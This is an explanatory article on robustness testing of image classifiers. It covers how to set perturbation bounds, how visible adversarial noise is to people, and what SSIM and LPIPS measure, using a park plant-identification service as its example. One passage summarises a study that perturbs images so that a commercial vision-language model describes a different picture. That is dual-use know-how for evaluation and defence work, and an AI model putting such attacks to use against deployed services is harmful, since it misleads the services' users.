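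Shrinking an image can also remove the perturbation. Going from 1024 to 224 pixels on each side merges about 21 pixels into one. If neighbouring values all rise by four steps, so does the merged value, but if they rise and fall by four at random, the changes largely cancel and leave less than one step. An attack avoids this loss if it computes the perturbation on small images and enlarges it afterwards, or if it includes the resizing in its calculations.

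The laboratory could also shrink the photographs itself, alter them at 224 by 224 pixels and submit the small files. This makes the attack simpler, but visitors to the park upload full-size pictures, so the test would skip the service's own resizing. If the parties accept this simplification, the plan should state the size of the submitted images beside the bound.

### A bound for the plant service

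The laboratory can apply the three grounds to a few hundred photographs outside the test set. It first computes the smallest distance between photographs of different species and removes duplicates and labelling errors. The bound must not exceed half the smallest distance that remains.

Next it attacks one of its own adversarially trained plant models at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, since images that fool a robust model are the most likely to mislead people. A botanist who doesn't know which pictures have been altered labels 200 of them at each bound, along with the originals. Suppose the botanist's labels change for none of the 200 at 4/255 or 8/255, and for 12 at 16/255. That rules out 16/255, because about 6% of the errors counted at that bound could be correct answers. At the two smaller bounds, the true rate of label changes could still be up to about 1.5%. This check tests only whether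 the label still fits, not whether a visitor could see that the picture had been altered.

Nothing about the prankster's situation favors a bound of 4/255 over 8/255. Other visitors have to recognize a plant in the photograph, but they never see the original, so the prankster can make changes well beyond 8/255. The larger bound is therefore closer to the threat, though 4/255 is defensible as a minimum requirement and makes the result easier to compare with published tests on photographs of similar size.

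The authority could keep 4/255 for the decision to buy and also repeat the two transfer attacks at 8/255, reporting that result separately. This would add 60,000 requests to the 61 million already agreed. The entry in the plan would then read: "$L_\infty$, 4/255 for all attacks and 8/255 for a second run of the transfer attacks, measured between the decoded original and the decoded altered file at the size submitted to the service."

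## What the bound says about visibility

An $L_\infty$ bound of 4/255 guarantees that no pixel value in an altered photograph differs from the original by more than four of the 255 steps, but people may still notice the change. IEEE's standard calls adversarial samples indiscernible without defining the word numerically, so a laboratory can follow the standard and still submit photographs with obvious noise.

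Researchers have often treated the norm as a measure of visibility without checking. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 measured attacks with a pixel norm. Of those 27, a fifth assumed without evidence that the norm matches human perception, half used it because other papers did, and the rest gave no reason.

A laboratory that describes its altered photographs as "imperceptible" is making a claim about people, and it needs people to test the claim.

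### Eight steps on a plain grey patch

The International Commission on Illumination (CIE) defines a lightness scale that runs from 0 for black to 100 for white, on which equal differences are meant to look about equally large. For a grey patch with 8-bit value $v$ on a standard screen, and for all but the darkest greys,

$$L^* = 116\,Y^{1/3} - 16, \qquad Y = \left(\frac{v/255 + 0.055}{1.055}\right)^{2.4}$$

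where $Y$ is the light from the patch as a share of the light from white. At grey level 128, $Y$ is 0.216 and the lightness is 53.6. Raising the level by eight steps to 136 gives a $Y$ of 0.246 and a lightness of 56.7. The difference is 3.1.

A commonly quoted threshold for telling two colours apart is a distance of about 2.3 in the CIE colour space that uses this lightness scale, a figure usually credited to Mahy, Van Eycken and Oosterlinck (1994). When two colours differ only in lightness, the distance is the difference in lightness. So at mid-grey a change of 8/255 is above the threshold, and a change of 4/255, which adds 1.6 to the lightness, is below it. A change of 8/255 adds 3.8 to a dark grey of level 40 and 2.8 to a near-white of level 240, so the same change in pixel value isn't equally visible everywhere, even on plain patches.

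This comparison doesn't prove that 4/255 is safe, because an attack doesn't shift the whole picture evenly. It can raise one pixel by four steps and lower its neighbour by four, so two pixels that used to match end up eight steps apart. The threshold also describes large plain patches next to each other, and a photograph of a foxglove has few of those.

### Texture, viewing distance and zoom

People notice a faint change less easily where the picture already varies strongly on a similar scale, an effect vision researchers call masking. Noise of four steps may be visible in a clear sky or on a smooth petal but not in gravel or dense leaves. An $L_p$ norm has the same value in both cases because it depends only on the perturbation, so two photographs altered within the same bound can differ greatly in how visible the alteration is.

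Pixel size and viewing distance determine how fine the noise looks. On a desktop monitor with pixels 0.25 mm wide, seen from 50 cm, about 35 pixels fit into one degree of the visual field. Noise that alternates from pixel to pixel has about 17 light-dark cycles per degree, which people can see if the contrast is high enough. On a phone with pixels 0.06 mm wide, held at 30 cm, about 87 pixels fit into a degree, and the same noise has about 43 cycles. Normal eyesight on an optician's chart corresponds to about 30 cycles per degree, so most people would see neighbouring pixels averaged together, which would largely cancel out the noise.

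A visitor who enlarges the phone picture four times to inspect a leaf may see noise that was invisible before, because zooming in lowers the noise to about 11 cycles per degree, where the eye is much more sensitive. Noise within the same bound can be invisible on a phone and obvious on a monitor, so any statement about visibility has to specify the display, the viewing distance and whether viewers could zoom.

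### How Sen and colleagues tested the norms

Sen and colleagues measured how far a picture could change before people noticed. They took three photographs common in attack research (a panda, a macaw and a cat), each 299 by 299 pixels, and prepared ten kinds of change for each. Eight followed simple patterns, such as a rectangle in the middle or randomly scattered dots, and moved every affected pixel value towards mid-grey by the same number of steps. The other two followed the perturbations that the fast gradient sign method and PGD had produced against a classifier.

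Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, none of whom used a phone. Participants started with the original image and pressed an arrow key to strengthen the change step by step until the picture looked just noticeably different. They could go back to the original to compare. If they saw nothing after 128 steps of a simple pattern, they could give up. Four extra trials contained a sudden, obvious change at step 20, and the researchers kept only the 42 people who responded to all four within two steps of it.

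The table gives the median number of steps at which people noticed some of the simple patterns.

| Photograph | What changed | Values changed | Steps before people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Red values, scattered | 288 | 62 |
| Cat | Red values around the eyes | 288 | 37 |
| Cat | All colours in a block of 8 by 12 pixels | 288 | 35 |
| Cat | All colours in a block of 101 by 101 pixels | 30,603 | 12 |
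| Panda | Red values, scattered | 288 | 57.5 |
| Panda | All colours of 96 scattered pixels | 288 | 31 |
| Panda | All colours in a block of 101 by 101 pixels | 30,603 | 6 |
| Panda | The whole picture | 268,203 | 9.5 |

These patterns allow a test of every norm at once. If a pattern changes $s$ values by $a$ steps each, its norm is

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_p = a\,s^{1/p}$$

for any $p$ above zero. Two patterns with the same $s$ and the same $a$ have the same norm whatever $p$ is. If some norm determined what people notice, they would notice both patterns at the same $a$. They didn't. On the cat, people noticed 288 changed values around the eyes at 37 steps, but needed 62 when the values were scattered. On the panda, changes to all three colours of a pixel stood out at 31 steps, while the same number of changes to red alone took 57.5. Both differences were far too large to be chance.

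For the panda, people noticed the change to the large block before the change to the whole picture, the reverse of the order expected from the norms. Changing the whole picture alters almost nine times as many values, so at equal strength it has the larger norm for every finite $p$. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the block stood out against the black and white fur. $L_p$ norms don't take such edges into account.

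### Both kinds of error at one bound

*Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), a later version of the study, shows that an $L_\infty$ bound of 8/255 can exclude successful attacks that people don't notice. The classifier called the cat a lynx once the small block on it had changed by 20 steps, but people didn't notice the block until it had changed by 35. A test with that bound would have excluded the attacks between 20 and 35 steps.

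For the panda, the error is the opposite, because a bound of 8/255 allows changes that people can see. They noticed the fast gradient sign perturbation when its largest change was four steps. Lowering the bound to 3/255 would exclude the visible perturbation, but it would also exclude even more of the invisible changes to the cat. Raising the bound would allow more of those invisible changes along with more visible changes to the panda, so no single value removes both errors.

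Sen and colleagues also calculated how badly each measure fits human perception. For each photograph, they took the ten altered versions in which people could just notice the change, measured each one's distance from the original, and divided the largest distance by the smallest. A measure that matched human perception would give a ratio of 1.

| Measure | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | 73,853 | 499,559 | 46,460 |
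| $L_2$ | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| $L_3$ | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| $L_\infty$ | 14.0 | 14.3 | 14.0 |

The very large $L_1$ ratios come mostly from comparing a change to the whole picture with a change to a single value, which about half of the participants never noticed. Real attacks rarely change only one value, so the ratios overstate the problem for most tests. But the $L_1$ norm is a poor measure of visibility even without those cases. On the panda image, the median $L_1$ norm at which participants noticed the change was about 120 times as large for the fast gradient sign perturbation as for the 96 scattered pixels.

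The 2019 paper instead compared the norms by how much the distances varied across all participants and kinds of change. The $L_3$ distances varied least, but still a good deal. A laboratory that replaced $L_\infty$ with $L_3$ would get only a somewhat better guess about visibility and would lose comparability with almost every published result.

Three photographs are a small sample, although one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a norm always matches perception. The participants also knew the picture was changing and could return to the original, so a park visitor who sees only the altered foxglove would probably notice less.

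In an earlier study, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) asked people what altered versions of small pictures showed, using handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. According to Sen and colleagues, people could assign different labels to two altered pictures at the same $L_0$, $L_2$ or $L_\infty$ distance from the original. Mislabeling a picture is a stricter criterion than noticing a change in it, since people can notice noise long before they mistake what the picture shows.

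### Three detection studies that disagree

More recently, researchers have asked people to pick out altered images at bounds commonly used in testing. Their results differ widely, even at the same bound.

*An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization* (Xu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to alter photographs of faces so that image generators can't learn to imitate the person. Twenty-six volunteers saw pairs of high-resolution photographs, an original beside its altered version, and answered either which one was altered or that both were the same. Each volunteer judged 30 pairs at each of three bounds, which gave 780 judgements per bound.

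Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed bird photographs of 224 by 224 pixels to 330 people recruited online. Participants first saw examples of unaltered pictures and of pictures altered at 1/255 and 8/255. Each participant then viewed 50 pictures, one at a time, and judged whether someone had altered them. The 50 pictures showed ten birds, each in its original version and altered at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255.

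In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) attack commercial models that answer questions about pictures. In one of their two studies, participants judged 50 pictures one by one, 25 unaltered and 25 from the researchers' own attack.

| | Xu and colleagues | Redgrave and Czajka | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Faces, high resolution | Birds, 224 × 224 | Mixed photographs |
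| Task | Choose from a pair, or "same" | Judge one picture | Judge one picture |
| Share altered | One in every pair | Four in five | Half |
| Spotted at 4/255 | 35% | More than half | Not tested |
| Spotted at 8/255 | 60.8% | Over 80% | 27.4% |
| Spotted at 16/255 | 88.3% | Not tested | 42% |

At a bound of 8/255, the share of altered images that people spotted ranges from about a quarter to more than four fifths across studies. The studies differ in several conditions at once, so nobody can say how much each contributes, but some clearly raise or lower the share.

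Xu and colleagues treat the 35% score at 4/255 as chance, because a person who picks one of three answers at random is right a third of the time. But every pair contained an altered picture, so "both the same" was always wrong, and a volunteer who saw no difference and said so would have scored 0%. A score of 35% could come from people who saw nothing and guessed, or from people who identified the altered picture in 35% of pairs and answered "both the same" for the rest. In the second case, about a third of the alterations were visible. The reported error rate doesn't distinguish between these cases.

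In the bird study, participants saw five versions of each photograph, so they could compare a picture with one they had seen a few minutes earlier. Most of the pictures were altered, and participants had learned from the examples what to look for. All of this should raise the share of pictures they call altered, and it may also raise the share of originals they wrongly call altered.

### Separating sensitivity from suspicion

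A person who calls every picture altered spots 100% of the alterations without seeing any of them. To tell whether people can see a change, a tester needs both the hit rate $H$, the share of altered pictures that people call altered, and the false alarm rate $F$, the share of originals that they call altered. Psychologists combine the two in a sensitivity index:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $z$ converts a share into the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the area to its left, so $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84) \approx 1$. If people can't tell altered pictures from originals, $H$ equals $F$ and $d'$ is 0, however readily they call a picture altered.

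In Zhao and colleagues' study, people spotted 42% of the altered pictures at 16/255 and wrongly flagged 2% of the originals, which gives a $d'$ of about 1.85. At 8/255, they spotted 27.4% and wrongly flagged 6.9%, for a $d'$ of about 0.9. A group that spotted 80% but also flagged 70% of the originals would have a $d'$ of 0.3. The 42% is low partly because participants were cautious about calling a picture altered. When they did, they were nearly always right, so "58% pass unnoticed" would understate how visible the noise was.

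### Four attacks at the same bound

The second study by Zhao and colleagues shows how much visibility depends on the attack when the bound stays the same. Ten people each saw 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks, all altered with a bound of 16/255. The researchers falsely told them that exactly half were altered and asked them to select the 20 that looked most altered.

| Attack | Share of its pictures selected | Average change per value, in steps |
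|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 84% | 13.8 |
| SSA-CWA | 54% | 15.0 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 32% | 9.7 |
| M-Attack | 30% | 7.7 |

Because every participant had to select half of the pictures, the four rates must average 50%, even if all four attacks were obvious or all four were invisible. The rates therefore rank the attacks but don't measure how often people would spot each one. The difference between 30% and 32% is also well within the variation between participants.

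The ranking is still informative. Attacks use different amounts of the change an $L_\infty$ bound allows. SSA-CWA changed values by 15 steps on average, almost the full 16, while M-Attack used about half. The two attacks with the smallest average changes were the ones people selected least often. Average change doesn't fully explain the ranking, since people selected AnyAttack far more often than SSA-CWA even though it changed values slightly less. The shape of AnyAttack's noise must have made it more conspicuous.

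A visibility result for one attack therefore doesn't apply to another at the same bound. If the park authority's laboratory checks only momentum attacks, it can't say how visible Square Attack's coloured stripes and blocks would be.

### Smaller bounds and what they cost

Redgrave and Czajka conclude that perturbations of 8/255 may be too noticeable for an attack to count as truly successful where people look at the pictures, and that smaller bounds deserve more attention. A test with a smaller bound can still be hard. In their experiments, AutoAttack at 1/255 cut an ordinary bird classifier's accuracy from 73.7% to 0.15%, and people did poorly at spotting alterations at that level.

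AutoAttack had full access to that classifier. Attacks without such access lose much of their strength as the bound shrinks. Zhao and colleagues tried to make Gemini 3.8 Flash, a commercial Google model, describe a different picture from the one it received. Their attack succeeded on 94% of pictures at 16/255, 69% at 8/255 and 20% at 4/255. If testers of a closed service choose a bound that keeps changes invisible to people, they may mainly measure the weakness of the available attacks. Reporting results at both a small and a larger bound shows how much of the result depends on changes that people might notice.

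### Noticing a change and being influenced by it

People can notice noise and still name the plant correctly. They can also fail to notice anything and still be influenced.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed people pictures for about a fifteenth of a second and asked them to choose between two labels. Perturbations made to fool classifiers also led people to choose the wrong label more often. As a control, the researchers flipped the same perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped perturbation had the same norm and degraded the picture about as much, but it misled people less, so the effect depended on the pattern and not just on the loss of quality.

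Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat, though neither showed a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than two steps.

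That is a slight preference in a forced choice, and it doesn't mean that anyone mistook the picture for a cat. A botanist asked to name the plant in a photograph altered at 2/255 would almost certainly give the same name as before. But the result shows that an alteration may affect people even if they can't point to it. A laboratory that wants to know whether people notice the alteration, change the label or lean towards another label needs a separate question for each.

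### Similarity scores: SSIM and LPIPS

Instead of asking people, a laboratory can calculate a score designed to follow human judgement more closely than a norm does. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two pictures in small windows, often seven pixels across, and averages the results. Within each window it multiplies three terms for brightness, contrast and structure:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_0\mu + C_1}{\mu_0^2 + \mu^2 + C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_0\sigma + C_2}{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma^2 + C_2}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{0,1} + C_3}{\sigma_0\sigma + C_3}$$

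Here $\mu_0$ and $\mu$ are the average values in the original and altered windows, $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma$ are their standard deviations, and $\sigma_{0,1}$ is the covariance between the two windows. The small constants prevent division by zero, and identical windows score 1.

Suppose an attack moves every value up or down by four steps at random. On a flat patch of sky, $\sigma_0$ is 0 and $\sigma$ is 4, and the SSIM score with the usual constants is about 0.79. On rough foliage with a standard deviation of 40, the score is about 0.995. The $L_\infty$ norm is 4/255 in both cases. SSIM captures some of the masking that $L_p$ norms don't measure.

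SSIM can still miss visible changes. Raising every value in a window by eight steps, from an average of 128 to 136, doesn't change contrast or structure and gives a score of 0.998, although the CIE calculation puts this change above the threshold for plain patches. Averaging over the whole picture also hides local damage. The large block in Sen and colleagues' study covers about 11% of the picture. If the windows inside it scored 0.9 and all the others scored 1, the whole picture would score 0.989.

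Sen and colleagues tested SSIM the same way as the norms, using one minus the score as a distance. When people just noticed a change, the largest distance was 27,913 times the smallest for the panda, 56,933 times for the macaw and 11,786 times for the cat. Changes to a single value probably account for much of this spread, since they barely affect an average over the whole picture. But the distances also differed clearly between two less extreme changes, the fast gradient sign perturbation and the change to the whole panda.

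Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), which Zhang, Isola and colleagues introduced in 2018, feeds both pictures through a neural network trained to recognize objects. At several layers $l$ it compares the network's internal responses $\hat r$ at each position, scales the differences with weights $w_l$, and adds them up:

$$\text{LPIPS} = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \big\lVert w_l \odot (\hat r^{\,l}_{hw} - \hat r^{\,l}_{0,hw}) \big\rVert_2^2$$

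$H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of the layer. A lower score means the pictures are more similar. The researchers fitted the weights to people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original, so the score reflects shapes and textures that SSIM's simple statistics leave out.

Those judgements recorded which distortion looked smaller, not whether either was visible, so LPIPS has no built-in threshold below which a change is invisible. LPIPS also averages over positions in the image, as SSIM does, so it can dilute the effect of a small but obvious patch.

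Adversarial perturbations pose a further difficulty for LPIPS because they are designed to disturb neural networks. Sen and colleagues didn't test LPIPS, but they measured distances in the last hidden layer of a classifier. For the macaw image, the median distance from the original was 1.8 with just-noticeable red dots and 13.6 with a just-noticeable PGD perturbation, over seven times as much, although people found the two changes equally hard to see. LPIPS uses several layers and fitted weights, which may reduce the problem, but an attacker can also design a perturbation to keep the LPIPS score low.

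As testers tend to do with such scores, Xu and colleagues report an SSIM of 0.986 for faces altered at 4/255 and describe the noise as imperceptible. Their volunteers' answers are better evidence of that than the score is, even though "both the same" is ambiguous. SSIM and LPIPS are useful for sorting thousands of altered pictures so that people can look at the worst ones first.

### Letting a panel choose the bound

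People can also judge visibility before the parties settle on a bound. Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) did this in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* for software that decides whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a paper ballot. In their scenario, an attacker has taken over a ballot printer and adds faint noise to blank bubbles so that the software reads them as votes. Unlike the prankster in the park, this attacker needs to keep voters from noticing the change, because a voter who finds a smudged bubble may report it.

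No customary bounds existed for these 40-by-50-pixel grey pictures. Kamal and colleagues printed altered bubbles at six strengths for each of six attacks, and a panel of six US election security experts decided by majority vote which strength counted as imperceptible.

| Limit on the attack | Strengths printed | Strength chosen |
|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ | 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 255, each over 255 | 16/255 |
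| $L_2$ | 1, 2, 3, 5, 15 and 45 | 2 |
| $L_1$ | 2, 4, 8, 20, 200 and 2,000 | 20 |
| $L_0$, in pixels | 1, 10, 20, 200, 500 and 2,000 | 1 |

The experts examined printouts because voters see ballots on paper. Printing changed the noise a great deal, with an SSIM below 0.5 between the noise in the file and the noise on the printed and scanned page for every attack. A judgement made on a screen might therefore not have held for the printed ballots.

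Because a panel sets the bounds for different norms by the same criterion, the results are easier to compare than those at customary bounds. On the printed ballots, the $L_1$ attack lowered one model's accuracy to 50.1%, and the $L_\infty$ attack lowered it to 54.0%. The $L_0$ attack had no effect on any of the four models.

That last result may be due more to the choice of strengths than to the norm. The panel accepted one changed pixel, and the next option was ten. An attack on five pixels might have passed the panel and done some damage. The $L_1$ options have the same tenfold gap, from 20 to 200. A second round of votes on strengths within these gaps would have narrowed both.

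A majority vote among six people can also pass noise that two of them could see. That rate is tolerable if one official glances at each picture, but if thousands of voters receive altered ballots, somebody will notice. Experts who know what adversarial noise looks like are probably stricter than ordinary voters, so their votes may overestimate how many voters would notice it.

For the park authority, visitors would make a better panel than security experts, since the question is what visitors see on their phones.

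### A visibility check on the requester's own photographs

The laboratory can check the agreed bound with about 30 people and 40 photographs. The numbers below are illustrative and suit a plan with four attacks.

1. Choose 40 plant photographs from outside the test set. Half should have large smooth areas such as petals or sky, and half should have dense texture.
2. Alter each photograph with all four attacks at the agreed bound of 4/255, using the laboratory's own models in place of the service. Save the files exactly as the test will submit them, and confirm that each is within the bound.
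3. Show every participant each photograph once, 20 of them altered and 20 not. Rotate the versions so that a photograph which one person sees altered appears unaltered to another. Tell participants that half are altered.
4. Use phones at normal brightness and let people hold them as they usually do. Record whether they zoom in. Repeat the session on a monitor with a few more people if rangers will review pictures in an office.
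5. Mix in three photographs altered at 64/255, and leave out the answers of anyone who misses them.
6. Calculate the hit rate and $d'$ separately for each attack, and again for the smooth and the textured photographs, using the false alarm rate from the matching originals.

Each attack then gets 150 judgements, five from each person. The 95% margin of error for a hit rate near 50% is about eight percentage points, or somewhat more because answers from the same person tend to be correlated.

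The parties should write down beforehand what result would justify calling the alterations hard to notice. They might require a $d'$ of at most 0.5 for the most visible attack. For example, a viewer who spots 34% of altered pictures and wrongly flags 18% of originals has a $d'$ of about 0.5.

If the bound fails, the authority doesn't have to lower it, because the prankster can succeed with visible noise. The laboratory would leave the word "imperceptible" out of the report and give the detection rates for each attack, along with the display and task used to measure them.

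## Why the bound is fixed before the attacks run

The park authority's plan sets the bound at 4/255 before the laboratory sends its first altered photograph. IEEE recommends this order without explaining it. There are four reasons for it: a score can't be interpreted without a bound, many attacks need a bound to run, a bound chosen after the results are known can determine the verdict, and a provider may have trained its classifier for one particular value. Some of these reasons only require the report to state the bound, so the parties could satisfy them even if they chose it at the end.

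### What a score means without a bound

In a given norm, robust accuracy can't rise as the bound grows, because a larger bound allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. If the bound is large enough, the result hardly depends on the classifier. With an $L_\infty$ bound of 0.5, the attacker can turn every photograph into the same plain grey image. The classifier gives this image at most one label, which is right for at most one class, so if the test set covers 100 species equally, robust accuracy can't exceed 1%. In an 8-bit file, a bound of 0.5 allows only 127 steps, which brings black up to 127 and white down to 128. A bound of 128/255 is enough to make the images identical.

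At a bound of 1, the attacker can replace the photograph with any other image, so robust accuracy is zero for any classifier that can return at least two labels. This explains a small difference in published advice. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends checking that accuracy falls to the level of random guessing at high distortion. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) lists as a warning sign an unbounded attack that succeeds on less than 100% of images.

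Accuracy usually collapses well before the bound is large enough to turn any image uniformly grey. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that one defence's accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 43.65% at 8/255, 10.70% at 16/255, 0.49% at 32/255 and zero at 64/255. Someone who chose the bound after seeing these results could report any of them as the classifier's robust accuracy.

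The bound also has to specify the norm. At the usual $L_2$ bound of 0.5, the best CIFAR-10 classifier tested by Scionis and colleagues still classified 77.1% of images correctly under AutoAttack. At an $L_\infty$ bound of 0.5, no classifier can exceed 10% accuracy under attack on ten equally common classes.

Measured robust accuracy can break the rule when an attack fails. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes a momentum attack on a network that reads marks on ballots. The network still scored 16% at a bound of 255/255 because its gradients were a poor guide for the attack. A tester can prevent one kind of inconsistency, a score that rises with the bound, by carrying results over. An altered image that fools the service at 4/255 also counts at 8/255, so the second run needs to attack only the images that the service still classifies correctly.

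Under this argument, the report must state the norm and the bound. A tester who chose the bound after running the attacks could still meet that requirement by printing the bound beside the score.

### Attacks that need a value to run

Fixed-bound attacks such as PGD and Square Attack can't start without a value for $\varepsilon$. A laboratory could run them at several bounds and choose the main result afterwards, but this takes much longer. To find the smallest successful bound between 1/255 and 16/255 by repeatedly halving the range, as Dong and colleagues do, a tester needs up to five runs per image. For Square Attack with 10,000 photographs and 3,000 requests per run, that is up to 150 million requests, or almost nine days at 200 per second.

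Minimum-norm attacks such as HopSkipJump don't need to be rerun for each bound, because one run covers them all. Scionis and colleagues have also turned AutoAttack's APGD into a minimum-norm attack that shrinks the permitted perturbation size when it finds an adversarial example and expands it when it doesn't. The technical reason for fixing the bound in advance is weakest for these attacks, but they also make it easiest to choose the bound late, because anyone who reads their output can see which bound makes the service look best.

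### Choosing the bound after seeing the results

Suppose the authority compares two services and obtains these invented results with the same images and attacks.

| $L_\infty$ bound | Service A | Service B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 70% | 62% | A |
| 4/255 | 40% | 48% | B |
| 8/255 | 5% | 30% | B |

Service A is more accurate at 2/255, and service B is more accurate at the two larger bounds. If accuracy falls evenly between the first two bounds, both services are 55% accurate at 3/255. A tester could make either service look better by choosing which bound to report. All three bounds appear in published research, so none would look odd in the report.

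The same freedom to choose the bound can decide whether a service passes or fails. With a pass mark of 45%, A passes at 2/255 and fails at 4/255, while B passes at both and fails at 8/255. Any service whose clean accuracy is above the pass mark passes at a bound of zero, and with any sensible pass mark every service fails at the grey-image bound, so the verdict changes somewhere in between. A tester can always find a bound that produces a fail but can't always find a useful one that produces a pass, because the smallest useful bound for an 8-bit file is 1/255, and an ordinary classifier may already fail there against an attacker with full access.

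A laboratory can let its results influence the bound without acting in bad faith. If its transfer attacks succeed on almost no images at 2/255, it may raise the bound to 8/255 to get a more informative result. The bound then depends on how weak the laboratory's attacks are, and the service may fail a test it would have passed under the original plan.

Scionis and colleagues measured how much the rankings of real classifiers depend on the bound. They ran AutoAttack on 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers and 10 ImageNet classifiers, with 1,000 images for each combination of model and norm, and ranked the classifiers at ten bounds. In the $L_2$ norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers moved by at least five places. In the $L_\infty$ norm, all ten ImageNet classifiers moved by at least two. One of the ten bounds was the usual one, and the other nine were percentiles of the smallest perturbation sizes at which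 the researchers' own attacks had fooled the classifiers. The bounds therefore cover a much wider range than the parties to a contract would normally dispute.

Rankings also exaggerate some of the changes. At the usual $L_2$ bound, five of the CIFAR-10 classifiers lie within 1.6 percentage points (16 images) of one another, so a small change can move a classifier several places. Other reversals are larger. One classifier, trained against $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ perturbations together, scored 58.9% at an $L_2$ bound of 0.5, while another, trained only against $L_\infty$ perturbations, scored 71.1%. The curves cross beyond that bound, and the first classifier then leads.

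In the $L_\infty$ norm, Scionis and colleagues observed only one pair that changed order above the usual bound. Much of the reordering in this norm probably happens at smaller bounds, where differences in clean accuracy still strongly affect the order. A buyer choosing between 4/255 and 8/255 may therefore see fewer reversals than one choosing between 1/255 and 4/255.

Dong and colleagues found another reversal, between two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, TRADES and PGD-AT. TRADES was more accurate at a bound of 0.05 (about 13/255), and PGD-AT at 0.15 (about 38/255). The second bound is larger than the 25/255 at which noise has reliably misled people labelling such pictures, so this reversal should hardly worry a buyer. The danger is a reversal between bounds that the parties could all defend, and they remove it by fixing one of those bounds before seeing the results.

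### Services trained for a particular bound

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) describes adversarial training as the dominant way to make classifiers robust. During training, developers repeatedly attack their own model within a chosen bound and adjust it to resist. The training bound affects which test bound suits the classifier. The defences in Dong and colleagues' comparison include one built for 2/255, two for 8/255 and three for 16/255.

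*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports lower robust accuracy for models trained with smaller bounds. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) compares several versions of adversarial training and finds that they all tend towards similarly low robustness when the test bound exceeds the training bound. A provider that trained its model at 4/255 therefore has a reason to propose a test bound of 4/255 and to resist one of 8/255.

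Accuracy need not fall suddenly once perturbations exceed the training bound. In Dong and colleagues' tests, the classifier trained for 2/255 had 34.3% accuracy against the basic iterative method at 8/255, compared with 48.3% and 56.8% for the two trained for 8/255. But the median perturbation needed to fool it was 0.016, or about 4/255, twice its training bound. The three classifiers were also trained with different methods, so the training bound can't account for the whole difference in accuracy.

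A drawback of fixing the test bound early is that a provider who knows it can train for it. In an example from OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), accuracy under an $L_\infty$ attack peaked once the training was strong enough to cover that attack. Stronger training lowered both clean accuracy and robustness to an $L_1$ attack. A provider may therefore score best at a known bound by training for that bound and ignoring larger or different perturbations.

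Such preparation gives the buyer what it asked for if the bound matches the threat, but the score may overstate the service's robustness if the bound is only a minimum requirement, as 4/255 is for the park. To limit this, the authority can choose the bound for its own reasons before asking the provider for a proposal, and have the provider name the exact version of the service before revealing the bound. It can also ask which norm and bound the provider used in training and, if the training bound matches the test bound, look at the result for a larger one. These steps don't help when a provider tests its own service, so readers of such a report should ask for the training bound themselves.

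### Reporting the whole curve instead

Some researchers would rather not choose a bound. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, call the bound and the norm "somewhat arbitrary choices" and propose treating robustness as a function of the bound. They plot the share of images that an attacker can cause to be misclassified. Most later papers plot the share that survives, which carries the same information:

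$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \text{share of images whose smallest adversarial perturbation is larger than } \varepsilon$$

A curve would have shown the authority that A leads at 2/255 and B leads from 4/255. Curves can also settle a comparison for every bound. In an $L_\infty$ example from Scionis and colleagues, one classifier's curve lies below another's throughout, so no choice of bound could favor the weaker one.

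They also propose a ranking that needs no single bound. Their Defense Optimality Index starts from the area under the classifier's curve, then divides it by the area for an imaginary best classifier, which resists each image as well as the best real classifier in the group does:

$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{area under the classifier's curve}}{\text{area under the best possible curve in the group}}$$

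The area under a whole curve equals the average smallest perturbation that fools the classifier, counting images it gets wrong from the start as zero. Suppose two photographs need perturbations of 2/255 and 6/255 to fool classifier C, and 4/255 and 3/255 to fool classifier D. The averages are 4/255 for C and 3.5/255 for D. The imaginary best classifier takes the larger value for each photograph, 4/255 and 6/255, which gives an average of 5/255. Dividing each classifier's average by 5/255 gives C an index of 80% and D an index of 70%. At a bound of 2/255, however, D withstands the attack on both photographs and C on only one.

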